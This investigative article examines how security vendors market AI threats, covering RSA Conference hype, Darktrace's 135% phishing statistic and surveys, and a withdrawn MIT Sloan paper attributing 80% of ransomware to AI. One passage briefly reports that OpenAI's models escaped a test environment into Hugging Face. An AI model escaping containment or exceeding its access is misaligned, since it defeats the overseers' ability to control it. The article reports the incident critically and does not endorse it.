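# How security companies market AI threats, and the practitioners who dispute their claims

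## How AI is sold at security conferences, and why vendors gain from fear

Cybersecurity vendors sell products and services that protect computers and networks. They range from large listed firms, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, to startups with a single tool. They usually sell to the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who decides what an organisation buys to defend itself. Practitioners do the daily work. Analysts sort through alerts, researchers track attacking groups, and incident responders establish what an intruder did after a break-in and get the victim running again. Many practitioners work for vendors, and some of the sharpest criticism of security marketing comes from these employees.

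Many vendors regularly publish threat reports, which describe recent attacks using data from the vendors' own customers. Defenders read these reports for information, but they also work as marketing, since a reader who learns from a vendor that some kind of attack is spreading also learns who sells protection against it. The industry has long called selling by frightening the buyer "FUD", short for "fear, uncertainty and doubt".

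Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, vendors have often argued that AI makes attackers too fast and too numerous for human defenders, so customers need AI too, preferably the vendor's. On one sales page, CrowdStrike argues that AI lets adversaries exploit gaps faster than people can respond, and that the customer should therefore rebuild its security operations centre (SOC, the team that watches a network for attacks) around AI agents. Computer Weekly's *AI claims are cheap* paraphrased the pitch as "attackers are using AI, so if you don't buy our AI, you're behind", and acknowledged some truth in it.

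The two claims need separate evidence. Attackers could use AI heavily and still fail against well-patched systems and good password practice. AI could also save defenders a lot of time even if attackers had never used it.

### What "AI-powered" can mean

Vendors apply the label "AI" to three kinds of software, which causes much of the confusion. Machine learning, the oldest, finds patterns in past data and flags whatever departs from them. Aditya Sood of the vendor Aryaka points out in Computer Weekly's *From promise to proof* that it has run spam filters, anomaly detection and fraud systems for over a decade. Generative assistants, often sold as "copilots", came with the language models behind ChatGPT. They summarise an incident or answer an analyst's question in plain English, and a person then decides what to do. Agentic AI uses software tools to carry out a series of steps on its own.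 For example, it might collect the logs around an alert, judge whether the alert is serious and cut a laptop off from the network. A bad decision by an agent can stop a working system, which is more serious than wasting an analyst's time with a bad summary.

One product name can cover several kinds of AI. When Palo Alto Networks (2024) launched "Precision AI", it described the product as combining machine learning, deep learning and generative AI, so buyers have to find out for themselves which one does what.

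"AI-native" is an even looser term. A commentary in Security Boulevard (2026) reserved it for systems designed around AI from the start, as opposed to decade-old platforms with AI features added. But the label has no agreed test, so any vendor can use it. Sood calls the abuse of such labels "AI washing", and his typical example is a vendor that renames ordinary rules or basic automation as "AI-powered".

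### The RSA Conference, 2023 to 2026

These labels spread most visibly at the RSA Conference (RSAC), the industry's main trade fair, which brings some 40,000 visitors and 600 exhibitors to the Moscone Center in San Francisco every spring. ABI Research (2024) says the conference sets the cybersecurity agenda for the year and that companies that gain recognition there may attract new investment.

The RSA Conference opened in April 2023, five months after generative AI became a public sensation. Rohit Ghai, chief executive of the identity-security company RSA, gave the opening keynote. Its central line, reported in Tech Newsday's *RSA Conference 2023* (2023), was "Without good AI, bad AI will take us for a ride." Ghai was making both sales claims at once, that AI is a threat and that defenders need AI to counter it. Rodger (2023) reported that Brian Palma, who ran the vendor Trellix, began his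 talk with a deepfake of himself demanding a ransom to appear in person.

It is less clear how prominent AI was on the exhibition floor that year. *Insights From The 2023 RSA Conference* (2023), by Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, called generative AI the nonstop talk of the town and told clients not to rush to adopt it. But Anton Chuvakin, a former industry analyst who works for Google and has reviewed the fair since 2006, wrote in Security Boulevard's *RSA 2023* (2023) that relatively few booths mentioned AI. He guessed that vendors had printed their materials before the excitement began. Both accounts could be right if speakers and demonstrators adapted within weeks but vendors did not update their signs.

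Some of the alarm came from people with nothing to sell. Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption algorithm, predicted at the 2023 conference that criminals would misuse ChatGPT's perfect English "on a massive scale", according to SiliconANGLE (2023), a technology news site. SiliconANGLE (2023) found that evidence of attackers using ChatGPT was still scarce at Black Hat, the security research conference held in Las Vegas each August.

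In May 2024, Forrester (2024) reported that every security product now included AI, under the names "AI-driven", "AI-powered" or "AI-native", and dismissed the "autonomous SOC", a security team that runs itself, as largely a pipe dream. Palo Alto Networks skipped the RSA Conference that week and launched Precision AI at its own event under the slogan "Counter AI with AI" (Acceleration Economy, 2024). Poremba's *Overheard at RSA Conference 2024* (2024), an article for IBM, put the number of sessions dealing with AI at over 100, about a quarter of the 425 sessions Forrester reported. Chuvakin was milder than Forrester this time. In Security Boulevard's *RSA (“RSAI”) Conference 2024 Powered by AI with AI on Top* (2024), he took the AI labels on every booth as a healthy sign that the industry was still finding out what generative AI was good for. Another analyst, Linthicum, told SiliconANGLE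 (2024) he worried that money spent on new AI features might come out of the core product that protects customers today.

The organisers' figures show the steepest rise. Zurkus (2025) wrote in *RSAC 2025 Conference Submission Trends* that AI-related talks made up about 5% of proposals as recently as 2023, and that over 40% of the more than 2,800 proposals for 2025 referred to AI, machine learning or agents. The 2025 description is broader, so part of the increase may come from how proposals were counted. Speakers also submit months ahead, so if the 5% is for the April 2023 conference, many of them probably wrote their proposals before ChatGPT was released. The growth is large even after allowing generously for both.

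In 2025 the focus shifted to AI agents. Hugh Thompson, the conference's executive chairman, opened by saying that AI had "changed everything", including how attackers operate, and Vasu Jakkal of Microsoft said security was the best, or at least the most serious, use of AI. ITPro's *RSAC Conference Day One* reported both remarks and counted seven companies with prominent AI components among the ten finalists in the Innovation Sandbox, the conference's startup contest.

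The reviewers were unimpressed by the agents. According to Forrester's *RSAC Conference 2025* (2025), agents completed tasks but not whole workflows, and left half-finished processes for an experienced employee to check. Chuvakin (2025), in *RSA 2025*, looked for a robust use of agents that delivered significant benefits and found none. He borrowed a distinction between security problems that are "AI addressable", meaning that AI helps but people still do much of the work, and those that are "AI solvable". He thought many problems were the former and few the latter. The sales talk reminded him of automation products from around 2015, which had also promised to take humans out of the SOC.

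The March 2026 fair was almost entirely about agents. Zurkus, in *Seven Trends Shaping RSAC 2026 Conference*, listed agentic AI among the leading themes of the proposals but gave no overall share for AI, so the organisers' figures for that share stop at 2025. The startup contest offers a rough substitute. S&P Global (2026) found that all but two finalists explicitly discussed agents, though "agentic" is a different measure from ITPro's "prominent AI components". George Kurtz, chief executive of CrowdStrike, gave a keynote that RSAC's *The Crash Test is Over* advertised with the line "By 2027, your smartest employee will be a machine." CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, Elia Zaitsev, told VentureBeat (2026) that there was almost no conceivable way for a security operations centre to keep up without its own agents.

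Forrester's *RSAC 2026* (2026) argued that vendors had added agentic AI to messages they could have used in 2006, such as the need for good identity controls. It also found that most of the "agentic SOC" products on show contained AI agents but did not meet Forrester's definition of agentic, which requires agents to interact with one another. Chuvakin, in Security Boulevard's *RSA 2026* (2026), wrote that a company that started in 2003 and has since added a chatbot for reading the manual is not "AI native". He advised buyers to ask vendors who say AI has improved their product for numbers showing how, where and by how much, and not to believe those who have no data. This test may rule out a useful product that lacks good measurements, but it puts the burden of proof on the seller.

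He also ran a discussion session on the "AI SOC" and found almost no enthusiasm for it, even though attendees had chosen to come. Several preferred to wait for their existing supplier to build the feature.

Others at the same conference saw a real change behind the slogans. S&P Global's analysts pointed to two recent events. In the weeks before the conference, thousands of people tried OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, often with few or no security controls. During the conference week, the AI company Anthropic accidentally revealed Mythos, a model with more advanced abilities to find and exploit software flaws. The analysts also described a need that predates the hype, as security operations teams leave more than 40% of alerts unaddressed on a typical day. In *Reflections on RSAC 2026* (2026), from IANS, a firm that advises security leaders, Nick Kakolowski saw plenty of vendor hype but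 judged that change inside businesses was starting to keep pace with it. His colleague Gina Glendening regretted that AI had crowded out the field's unsolved basic problems. ISACA (2026), a professional association, went furthest and declared the agent revolution "already here".

These observations are good evidence that companies are letting AI agents operate on their networks and need to control them, and Chuvakin himself welcomed the new products for that job. They are weaker evidence for the sales message that companies should hand the SOC over to agents. S&P Global wrote that organisations were not ready for full automation. VentureBeat cited a Cisco survey of its own enterprise customers, which found that 85% had AI agent pilots of some kind and 5% had agents in production.

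### Black Hat 2026

By August 2026 the industry had a real incident to argue about, because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI presented new details at Black Hat. Geller (2026) wrote in *How AI anxieties dominated the summer’s big cybersecurity conference* that it was hard to overhear a conversation there about anything but AI, and that few people had clear answers about how it would affect them.

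Vendors immediately used the incident to promote AI defenses. Patrick Duffy of Dropzone AI, which launched an AI "threat hunter" at the show, said in SiliconANGLE's *Finding big money for AI and a smaller world for security* (2026) that no human team could start a thousand investigations at the same time. Kurtz later analyzed the attack in his keynote at CrowdStrike's own conference, and CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026) reported that he cited it in arguing that defenders should get the most advanced AI models. They had a point, because an AI system had carried out a real intrusion, which was still speculation in 2023. However, the intruder was a laboratory's own model under test, so the incident is weak evidence of how often criminals do the same.

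Jason English, who wrote the SiliconANGLE column, saw "overfunded agentic security startups" on the conference floor but also found real value among them. He considered it settled that AI was not replacing expert staff. In WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), Tony Anscombe of the vendor ESET complained that speakers in a vast array of talks blamed AI for the threats they discussed. He argued that people set AI's tasks and limits and should answer for the results.

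### Why fear pays

Comparing two security products is hard for a CISO even when both sellers are honest. One CISO in manufacturing, responding to Gartner's *What are the most important questions security leaders need to ask vendors*, wrote that every vendor claims to have AI but that it is difficult to get a clear answer about what it does; sometimes the product turns out to be traditional software with a new label. The difficulty is older than AI. Chuvakin quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who observed in 2008 that most people at the RSA Conference could not understand what the products did.

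Customers can have trouble judging a security product even after they have used it. A prevented attack usually leaves nothing for them to see, so a year without a breach looks much the same whether the product stopped twenty intruders or nobody tried to break in. The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in 1970, with used cars as his example. When buyers cannot tell good products from bad, they will not pay extra for good ones, so sellers lose the incentive to make them. Sellers compete instead on what buyers can see, such as a famous name, a large booth or an alarming story.

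Competition also pushes vendors to make bigger claims. Chuvakin's 2024 review cites estimates of 3,000 to 5,000 security vendors worldwide. In SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity’s Marketing Dilemma*, a former Gartner analyst argued that the market can't support that many, and that for a while a company finds it cheaper to escalate its marketing than to invent something. He had met marketers whose bonuses depended on their employer's place in Gartner's product rankings. He also said that a shortage of experienced staff leads marketing departments to advertise whatever they can count, even when the number means little to customers.

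Threats are easy to count, and the companies that count them often sell the remedy. Their figures can mislead even when they are accurate. In a 2024 announcement, Palo Alto Networks said that attackers were making heavy use of AI and then, with the words "To quantify it", gave its daily totals of 2.3 million new threats detected and 11.3 billion blocked. Those totals cover threats of every kind, with no estimate of how many involved AI, yet the company used them as a reason to adopt Precision AI urgently.

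Journalists need figures, and a vendor's are often the only ones available by the deadline. In his 2026 keynote, Kurtz gave CrowdStrike's latest figures for breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and the move to a second system. The average had fallen from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes, and the fastest case on record took 27 seconds. VentureBeat reported all three figures correctly near the top of its article but ended by saying that the response window had shrunk "from 48 minutes to 27 seconds". This compares the 2024 average with the fastest single case, which makes a fall of about 40% look like one of 99%.

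The people selling AI security products may believe their own claims. Forrester's *“The Blob” Is Poisoning The Security Industry* describes salespeople, marketers and investors who have repeated lines such as "AI solves the detection problem" to one another for so long that they can no longer tell the message from reality. The practitioners Forrester meets, by contrast, ask how to store the right logs without overspending.

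Vendors see attacks on their customers that no university or newspaper can observe, and a firm with a wide view may well notice a new technique first, so ignoring everything vendors publish would mean losing useful information. In 2026, Forrester advised vendors to share such intelligence as openly as they could, outside any sales pitch. The SecurityWeek article warns that exaggeration also hurts vendors, because false claims are exposed in trials or, worse, in live use, making buyers sceptical and slowing sales. The critics have commercial interests too. Forrester sells guidance to the audience it warns, and Chuvakin's employer competes with some of the companies he mocks.

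A careful buyer can check many of a vendor's claims. *AI claims are cheap* recommends a pilot on the customer's own network that measures false alarms and missed attacks. Such a pilot will also show within months whether a product halves investigation time as promised. A claim that AI-driven attacks have doubled worldwide is much harder to check, because the vendor making it usually holds the data.

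## Darktrace's 135 percent figure and its yearly surveys

Darktrace, a British vendor founded in 2013, was selling AI long before ChatGPT. Its main technique is anomaly detection. Verdict, a business technology site, described the software in 2021 as mapping normal behaviour on a customer's systems and then looking for departures from it. This can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but unusual behaviour is often harmless.

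On 3 April 2023, Darktrace (2023) announced an upgrade to its email product. In the same press release, the company reported a research finding that "novel social engineering attacks" on its customers had risen by 135% from January to February, "corresponding with the widespread adoption of ChatGPT". Social engineering means tricking a person into giving an attacker money, passwords or access.

### What Darktrace counted

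In a blog post, Max Heinemeyer, then Darktrace's chief product officer, defined a novel phishing email as one whose language differs strongly from that of other phishing emails in meaning and sentence structure (Heinemeyer, 2023, *Cyber Security Threats*). Darktrace's examples were longer texts, longer sentences and more punctuation.

AI plays no part in this definition. A long, polite letter about an unpaid invoice could well count even if a criminal wrote it without AI, while a scam that ChatGPT wrote in the usual style would not. Darktrace also described no test of whether AI had written the emails. Heinemeyer said in the press release that "Defenders are up against sophisticated generative AI attacks". He was more careful three weeks later, when he told IT Brew that the firm could not demonstrate causation or correlation and did not want to fuel AI hype (*Phishers may already be using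 AI to improve their attacks*, 2023).

The announcement also lacked a base number. Suppose, with invented figures, that customers received 20 novel phishing emails per million messages in January and 47 in February. That is a 135% rise, but most employees would never see such an email. The same percentage rise from 20,000 to 47,000 per million would be an emergency.

Darktrace explained its method only in a footnote, which describes the figure as the average change across customers' installations "with control of outliers". If Darktrace averaged each installation's percentage, a tiny customer would count as much as a huge one. For example, if one customer went from 2 such emails to 7, a rise of 250%, and another went from 1,000 to 1,200, a rise of 20%, the average rise would be 135%, but the total would grow by only about 20%. Controlling for outliers would weaken this effect, but Darktrace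 did not explain how it did so.

The comparison period was also short, and both January and February came after ChatGPT's release. Without figures for the previous autumn or earlier winters, nobody outside the company could tell whether such a jump was unusual.

Heinemeyer also wrote that the total number of email attacks on Darktrace's customers had stayed steady since ChatGPT's release, while attacks that relied on malicious links had declined, a finding that received less attention. The 135% figure therefore describes a change in the mix of attacks. Information Age's *Darktrace warns of phishing scam powered by ChatGPT* had similarly reported Darktrace's earlier research as a shift in tactics more than a new wave of attackers.

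Generative AI is a reasonable explanation for longer and better-punctuated emails, and Darktrace may have noticed a real change early. But attackers had other reasons to rely more on persuasion. ITPro's *Novel social engineering attacks soar 135% amid uptake of generative AI* mentions that in 2022 Microsoft disabled the Office macros criminals had used to install malicious software through attached documents.

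Darktrace had measured a rise in the kind of email its product is designed to catch, and Heinemeyer then used the 135% figure as a sales argument. He wrote that it showed email filters trained on past attacks were inefficient, and ended by recommending "AI that knows you", Darktrace's description of its own product.

### From "corresponding with" to "driven by"

Darktrace had written that the trend "suggests" a role for generative AI. The technology site BetaNews kept that word in its article but not in its headline, *Novel social engineering attacks surge by 135 percent driven by generative AI*. On 4 April, Stu Sjouwerman of KnowBe4, which sells security training, referred readers to BetaNews for the full story. In *Social Engineering Attacks Utilizing Generative AI Increase by 135%*, Sjouwerman (2023) described the increase as coming "from Generative AI" and then promoted his company's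 training. The head of another vendor, quoted in DefensX's *Novel Social Engineering Attacks Exploding in Growth*, said the trend "clearly illustrates" that generative AI was helping attackers, and urged companies to buy software that warns users about suspicious messages.

The BetaNews headline also appears in a database of AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The entry, *Novel social engineering attacks surge by 135 percent driven by generative AI*, has an AI-generated summary and a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views. It still puts a causal claim on the site of a respected public body, based on the same evidence that Darktrace published with its product launch.

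Some journalists were more careful. ITPro used the phrase "amid uptake of generative AI" in its headline and pointed out that attacks with AI-driven malware had been rare.

### Darktrace's later figures

Darktrace became more cautious for a while. In September 2023, its technology chief wrote in *Preparing Security Defenses For the AI Cyber Attack Era* (Stockdale, 2023) that attackers' use of AI was "still in its infancy" and listed the 135% figure among "potential indicators" of change. The company then found a further 35% rise in novel social engineering from September to December 2023. According to the technology news site Techzine, Darktrace said that it could not confirm a link to AI but that the continued increase suggested one.

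This time Darktrace also gave a total. Its customers received 2,867,000 phishing emails in December, 14% more than in September. If Darktrace counted novel emails and all phishing emails in the same way, the novel emails' share grew by about 18%, a real increase but much smaller than 135%.

Darktrace's *How Phishing Attacks Are Becoming Harder to Identify* (2024) classed 38% of more than 10 million phishing emails from those four months as novel social engineering. It is hard to see how so many could differ strongly from other phishing emails unless Darktrace was comparing them with an older set. Heinemeyer had told IT Brew that the company compares new attacks with prior ones. In that case, the share may rise simply because the language of phishing changes over time, whether people or AI write it.

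Darktrace's claims later became stronger. It had found that 28% of phishing emails from late 2023 were over 1,000 characters long and wrote that attackers were "potentially" using generative AI. *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) put the share of malicious emails over that length at 33% for 2025 and called it a sign of "probable LLM [large language model] usage", although people also write emails that long. *State of AI Cybersecurity 2025* (2025) had also said that the 135% increase happened "over the course of 2023", although the original figure measured a change between two months.

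Darktrace properly documented the figures on Black Friday phishing that it published in November 2026. In a note, the company defined which emails counted, named October as the baseline and excluded simulated phishing. Average daily volumes in the first three weeks of November were more than 13 times October's. The rise has an obvious seasonal cause, and it shows that one category of phishing can grow this quickly without any change in the attackers' technology.

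The company's evidence for attackers' use of AI has also improved. In the same month, it described three investigations involving ARTEX, an open-source system in which AI agents carry out attacks. It relied on technical traces in customers' systems, such as connections to servers that others had already tied to ARTEX campaigns. These traces are much stronger evidence than the date of ChatGPT's release, though three cases are too few to establish how common such attacks are.

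### The State of AI Cybersecurity surveys

Darktrace has also published a yearly survey since 2024. In the 2025 edition, 26.8% of respondents strongly agreed and 46.8% somewhat agreed that AI-powered cyber-threats "are already having a significant impact on my organization", a total of 74%. Among chief information officers and CISOs the share was 78%, and Darktrace led its publicity with the higher figure. Security Today's *78 Percent of CISOs Seeing Significant Impact from AI-Powered Cyber Threats* reported it as a 5% increase on 2024 and included a comment from Darktrace's chief executive, Jill Popelka, that the need for AI in security operations had never been more urgent.

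The share among all respondents has been flat for three years. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) puts it at 73%, and the matching figure for 2025 is 74%. The first survey also found 74%, although Darktrace's *The State of AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) paraphrased the answer as AI-powered threats being "a significant issue". With some 1,500 respondents, chance alone can move such a result by about two points. The increase among CISOs may also be due to chance. They and other senior leaders made up about 30% of the 2025 sample, or some 450 people, and in groups of that size chance could produce a five-point difference between two years.

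In its 2025 report, Darktrace itself confused two groups from the previous year's survey, writing that 72% of participants had felt inadequately prepared for AI-powered threats. Its 2024 article gives 72% for security administrators alone and about 60% for all participants. The mistake made the improvement to 45% in 2025 look much larger than it was.

Most of the people surveyed were managers. For the 2026 edition, Darktrace and a research firm, AimPoint Group, questioned 1,540 people in 14 countries in October and November 2025. Executives made up 29% and directors, managers and team leads 47%, while only 8% were operators, analysts or incident responders. In the 2025 edition, 65% of security operations practitioners, the people closest to the attacks, agreed that AI-powered threats were having a significant impact, compared with 78% of executives. Executives may have overestimated the threat,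 or they may have been thinking of budgets and questions from the board, which AI threats can affect even if the organisation has never faced an AI-powered attack.

A more basic problem is that respondents usually can't tell whether an attacker used AI. Darktrace wrote in 2024 that there were "few, if any, reliable methods" for finding out, and in 2025 that it was "all but impossible". Respondents were also often wrong about the AI in their own security products. In 2025, 63% believed that these products used only or mostly generative AI, which Darktrace said was rarely true. If security staff misjudge software they have bought and can inspect, their impressions of an unknown attacker's software deserve little weight. Darktrace added a disclaimer that the findings were subjective opinions and not independently verified data.

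For its 2023 research, Darktrace commissioned a poll of about 6,700 employees, 70% of whom said they had noticed more scam emails and texts in the previous six months. Yet the company's count of email attacks had been steady since ChatGPT's release. The findings could both be correct, since the poll and the count did not cover exactly the same periods or populations, but anyone who had only the poll would have concluded that attacks were rising sharply.

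News sites often reported the surveys as if they had counted attacks. TechRound wrote that 74% of respondents to the 2024 survey "have experienced" AI-powered threats. That July, *Report reveals that three quarters of UK businesses have been impacted* (Joseph, 2024) based its headline on a survey of over 200 British security leaders and practitioners. TechRadar's *AI-powered cyber threats are becoming the biggest worry for businesses everywhere* correctly attributed the 78% to CISOs, but a paragraph later attributed it to the whole sample of 1,500.

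The surveys are better evidence of what security managers believe and plan to buy than of the attacks themselves, for which Darktrace's threat reports are a better guide. In 2025, 64% planned to add AI-powered tools and 11% planned to hire more security staff, which is useful for a vendor to know. Sivesind (2026), in *Darktrace Threat Report*, summarised the latest threat report as showing that compromised identities, which let attackers log in as legitimate users, were the most consistent threat. This does not contradict the survey, because AI may help criminals steal those identities, but it gives defenders something specific to fix.

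### Doubts about Darktrace's own AI

Darktrace had earlier faced criticism over the AI in its product. In autumn 2021 the London broker Peel Hunt advised investors to sell the company's shares, which promptly fell by almost a quarter. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Peel Hunt reported that many customers "felt it was more of a glorified rule/pattern-based system" than the marketing had led them to expect. The broker also ranked Darktrace's research spending third lowest among 26 comparable companies. The Stack also cited figures from The Economist showing that Darktrace had spent 82% of a year's revenue on sales and marketing and 6% on research and development.

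According to Verdict, Darktrace replied that Peel Hunt had looked only at its network product and underestimated the range of its technology, and that satisfaction among its 5,900 customers remained "industry-leading". Darktrace's *Final Results* (2021), published that September, reported that its research and development staff had grown by 48% in a year to 241, out of some 1,600 employees.

The customers' remark is evidence of what they perceived, and the number of customers is unstated. The spending figures are firmer evidence, but they show the company's priorities, not the quality of its software. An analyst at the research firm IDC took a middle position, telling Verdict's sister publication that Darktrace had been very innovative when it started but that competitors had caught up.

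Darktrace kept growing despite the criticism. The private equity firm Thoma Bravo bought it in 2024, and by December 2026 Darktrace said it protected 10,000 organisations, up from 5,605 in June 2021. Those numbers show commercial success, but only a test can show how many attacks the software catches. In its 2023 press release, Darktrace said its own comparison showed its email product responding to new attacks an average of 13 days earlier than the fastest of 16 outside sources. The release gave no false alarm rate, although rivals had long complained, according to The Stack, that Darktrace's system "only finds what is different, not malicious".

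## The withdrawn paper that blamed AI for 80 percent of ransomware attacks

Darktrace published its figures under its own name, so readers knew they came from a company with something to sell. In April 2025, a bolder claim appeared under the name of a famous university. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals data so the attacker can demand payment.

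Michael Siegel directs Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research group at MIT's business school, and Sander Zeijlemaker is a research affiliate there. The other two authors worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk. One of them, Vidit Baxi, co-founded the company.

### From publication to removal

The MIT group first promoted the paper to its own audience, linking to it in Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) and in the group's *AI Cybersecurity Conference Meeting Summary*. A post on MIT Sloan's blog then brought the results to a wider public, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

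The trade press picked up the claim in September, and the Financial Times cited it too. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote that AI had "powered" the attacks and that criminals were deploying agents that could run a campaign from reconnaissance to extortion. Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) reported that attackers had used AI "80.8% of the time".

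The exaggeration these writers repeated is in the paper itself. Its subtitle is "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven", and its summary makes the same claim. But the body of the paper attributes 80.83% of attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", which means only that the groups behind those attacks used AI for something.

In autumn 2025, Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher who investigates break-ins for a living, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and most of its findings nonsense. Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, wrote on LinkedIn that he burst out laughing at the title and laughed harder at the methodology. MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews".

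TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reported Siegel's reply that the authors were working as fast as possible on a new version. He said their main points were that AI use in ransomware attacks is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare now. If researchers still have to find a way to measure AI use, the 80.83% figure cannot be a measurement of it. TechRadar took Siegel to mean that the paper had never asserted a definitive global percentage, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's subtitle.

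No revised version seems to have appeared by December 2026. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025), which covers the last quarter of that year, does not mention the paper or its removal and still lists Siegel as a director.

### Where the 80.83% comes from

The paper counts 2,811 ransomware attacks and assigns 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to eight "AI-enabled" groups. It describes the 2,811 as all the ransomware attacks its authors found for 2023 and 2024, so most readers would assume that they were.

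But a later table in the paper lists yearly attack counts for the "top 10 AI-associated" ransomware groups, and the 2024 counts add up to 2,811. The eight "AI-enabled" groups are those ten without Play and Medusa.

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | What the paper cites for the group |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
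| BlackBasta | 189 | US government advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Darktrace article about detecting an infection |
| DragonForce | 84 | Vendor's web page about one victim |
| FunkSec | 74 | Vendor's article about an "alleged" AI-powered group |
| **The eight "AI-enabled" groups** | **2,272** | |
| Play | 340 | Nothing |
| Medusa | 199 | Nothing |
| **All ten "AI-associated" groups** | **2,811** | |

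The percentage is therefore the share of ten groups' attacks that came from the eight groups the authors had already linked to AI. If they had also counted Play and Medusa as AI-enabled, the result would have been 100%. The total excludes attacks by every other ransomware gang, so the calculation cannot give AI's share of all ransomware attacks, even if the authors were right about all eight groups.

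An outside count also suggests that 2,811 is too low for all of 2024, let alone for two years. GBHackers (2025) reported figures from the threat intelligence firm Cyfirma, which counted 280 ransomware victims in January 2024 and 510 in January 2025. Even at the January 2024 rate, the year would have had 3,360 victims. This is a rough check, because firms count victims differently.

The paper does not explain where its attack counts came from. Many such counts rely on leak sites, where gangs publish data stolen from victims. CISA's *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors* (2023), an advisory on LockBit from the US government's cybersecurity agency and its partners, warns that LockBit's sites omit victims who pay promptly and may name others months after the attack.

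The paper also contains smaller errors. It gives the period as 2023–2024, but the ten groups' attacks in those two years come to 5,562, almost twice the stated total. One table swaps the figures for ALPHV and BlackBasta, which leaves the sum unchanged. The paper also lists 117 attacks by RansomHub in 2023, although CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2024) dates that group's start to February 2024. The 117 may be attacks under its earlier names, Cyclops and Knight, but the paper doesn't explain the figure.

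These numbers also don't support Siegel's statement that AI use in ransomware is increasing. The eight groups carried out 2,262 attacks in 2023 and 2,272 in 2024. The method could hardly have detected an increase in AI use anyway, because it counts a group as AI-enabled in both years even if the group first tried a chatbot in December 2024.

Another study from Siegel's own research group, a paper on the UN's cybercrime treaty by Stuart Madnick and Angelica Marotta, analysed just over 70 documented AI-related incidents of all kinds from 2023 to 2025. Madnick and Marotta were examining how the law applies and may not have tried to find every case, but their three-year total is still far below the 2,272 AI-driven ransomware attacks claimed for a single year.

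### Counting by group

The paper counted every attack by a ransomware group as an AI attack if the group had some link to AI. According to Hutchins, attackers met the paper's test for "used AI" if they were known to use it "for anything in any capacity". CrowdStrike produced its 89% figure similarly.

Counting by group works especially badly for ransomware, because most of the large gangs rent out their software to "affiliates", who carry out the break-ins and share the ransom. If one LockBit affiliate asked a chatbot to translate a ransom note, this method would count all 815 LockBit attacks that year as AI attacks, including those by affiliates who didn't know him. The CISA advisory on LockBit warns that the group has many unconnected affiliates and that their methods differ significantly from one attack to the next.

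Counting by group also requires good evidence that each group uses AI, which is the paper's weakest point. Its sources for LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, which account for three-quarters of the 2,272 attacks, are four US government advisories. Beaumont objected that CISA "never said AI anywhere".

He was slightly wrong about LockBit. The advisory mentions AI once, in its advice on staff training, which warns that tools such as ChatGPT make malicious emails harder to tell from real ones. It does not say that LockBit used them. It lists 39 ordinary programs that LockBit's affiliates misused, such as remote-access software and password recovery tools, and none is a generative AI tool. The advisory dates from 2023, so it could not have shown what LockBit did in 2024. The RansomHub advisory does not mention AI. It describes affiliates getting in through phishing, known software flaws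 and "password spraying", or trying likely passwords on many accounts.

The evidence for the other four groups is uneven. For Akira, the paper cites a page headlined "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a forecast and can't show what Akira did the year before. The titles of the Cactus and DragonForce sources don't mention AI. Only the FunkSec source, an article by the vendor Check Point, has a title that connects the group's existing operations with AI, and that title calls FunkSec an "alleged" top group.

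If only FunkSec kept the label, the share would fall from 80.83% to 2.6%, or 74 of 2,811 attacks. Adding Akira based on the forecast would raise it to 13.8%. Neither number is an estimate of how much ransomware involved AI, since both use the flawed total and count attacks by group. The difference between 2.6% and 80.83% comes entirely from which groups get the label.

The advisories don't mention AI, but these gangs may still have used it, because a criminal who asks a chatbot to fix a script may leave no trace of that on the victim's network. Beaumont and Hutchins both said that they had monitored many of the groups themselves and that the paper's claim was untrue. Their accounts deserve more weight than the paper's citations, because tracking such groups was part of Hutchins's job and Beaumont investigates these attacks. But neither supplied evidence that outsiders could check, and neither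 could have seen everything the criminals typed into a chatbot, so the real share for 2024 is unknown.

### Old malware relabelled as AI

The paper's examples suggest how so many groups came to be counted as using AI. It describes WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, as "AI-powered self-propagating attacks". Both were worms, programs that follow fixed instructions to copy themselves from one computer to the next, and worms had been spreading this way for decades without AI.

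A chapter on the capabilities of "AI-powered ransomware" makes the same mistake with later malware. It credits AI when Clop picks out valuable files, Maze alters its own code to avoid detection, REvil adjusts its ransom to the victim's finances and Conti searches a network for backups. A programmer can write rules for most of this, and a criminal can look up a company's revenue. The paper also says that LockBit 3.0 uses AI models to choose when to start encrypting, often at night or on weekends, but a person could set that schedule without AI. It says the malware switches off security software without direct human intervention, while CISA lists the ready-made tools that affiliates use to do this.

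The chapter describes Emotet as ransomware with "AI-like features", then in the next sentence correctly calls it a loader, a program that installs other malware. Beaumont singled out this example because, he said, Emotet had not existed for many years. Hutchins added that several of the groups had died out before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model.

Removing the defunct groups Maze, REvil, Conti and Ryuk would not change the 80.83%, because they are not among the ten groups counted. They do show how broadly the paper applied the term "AI". If any kind of automation counts as AI, nearly every ransomware group since the 1990s would qualify as using it.

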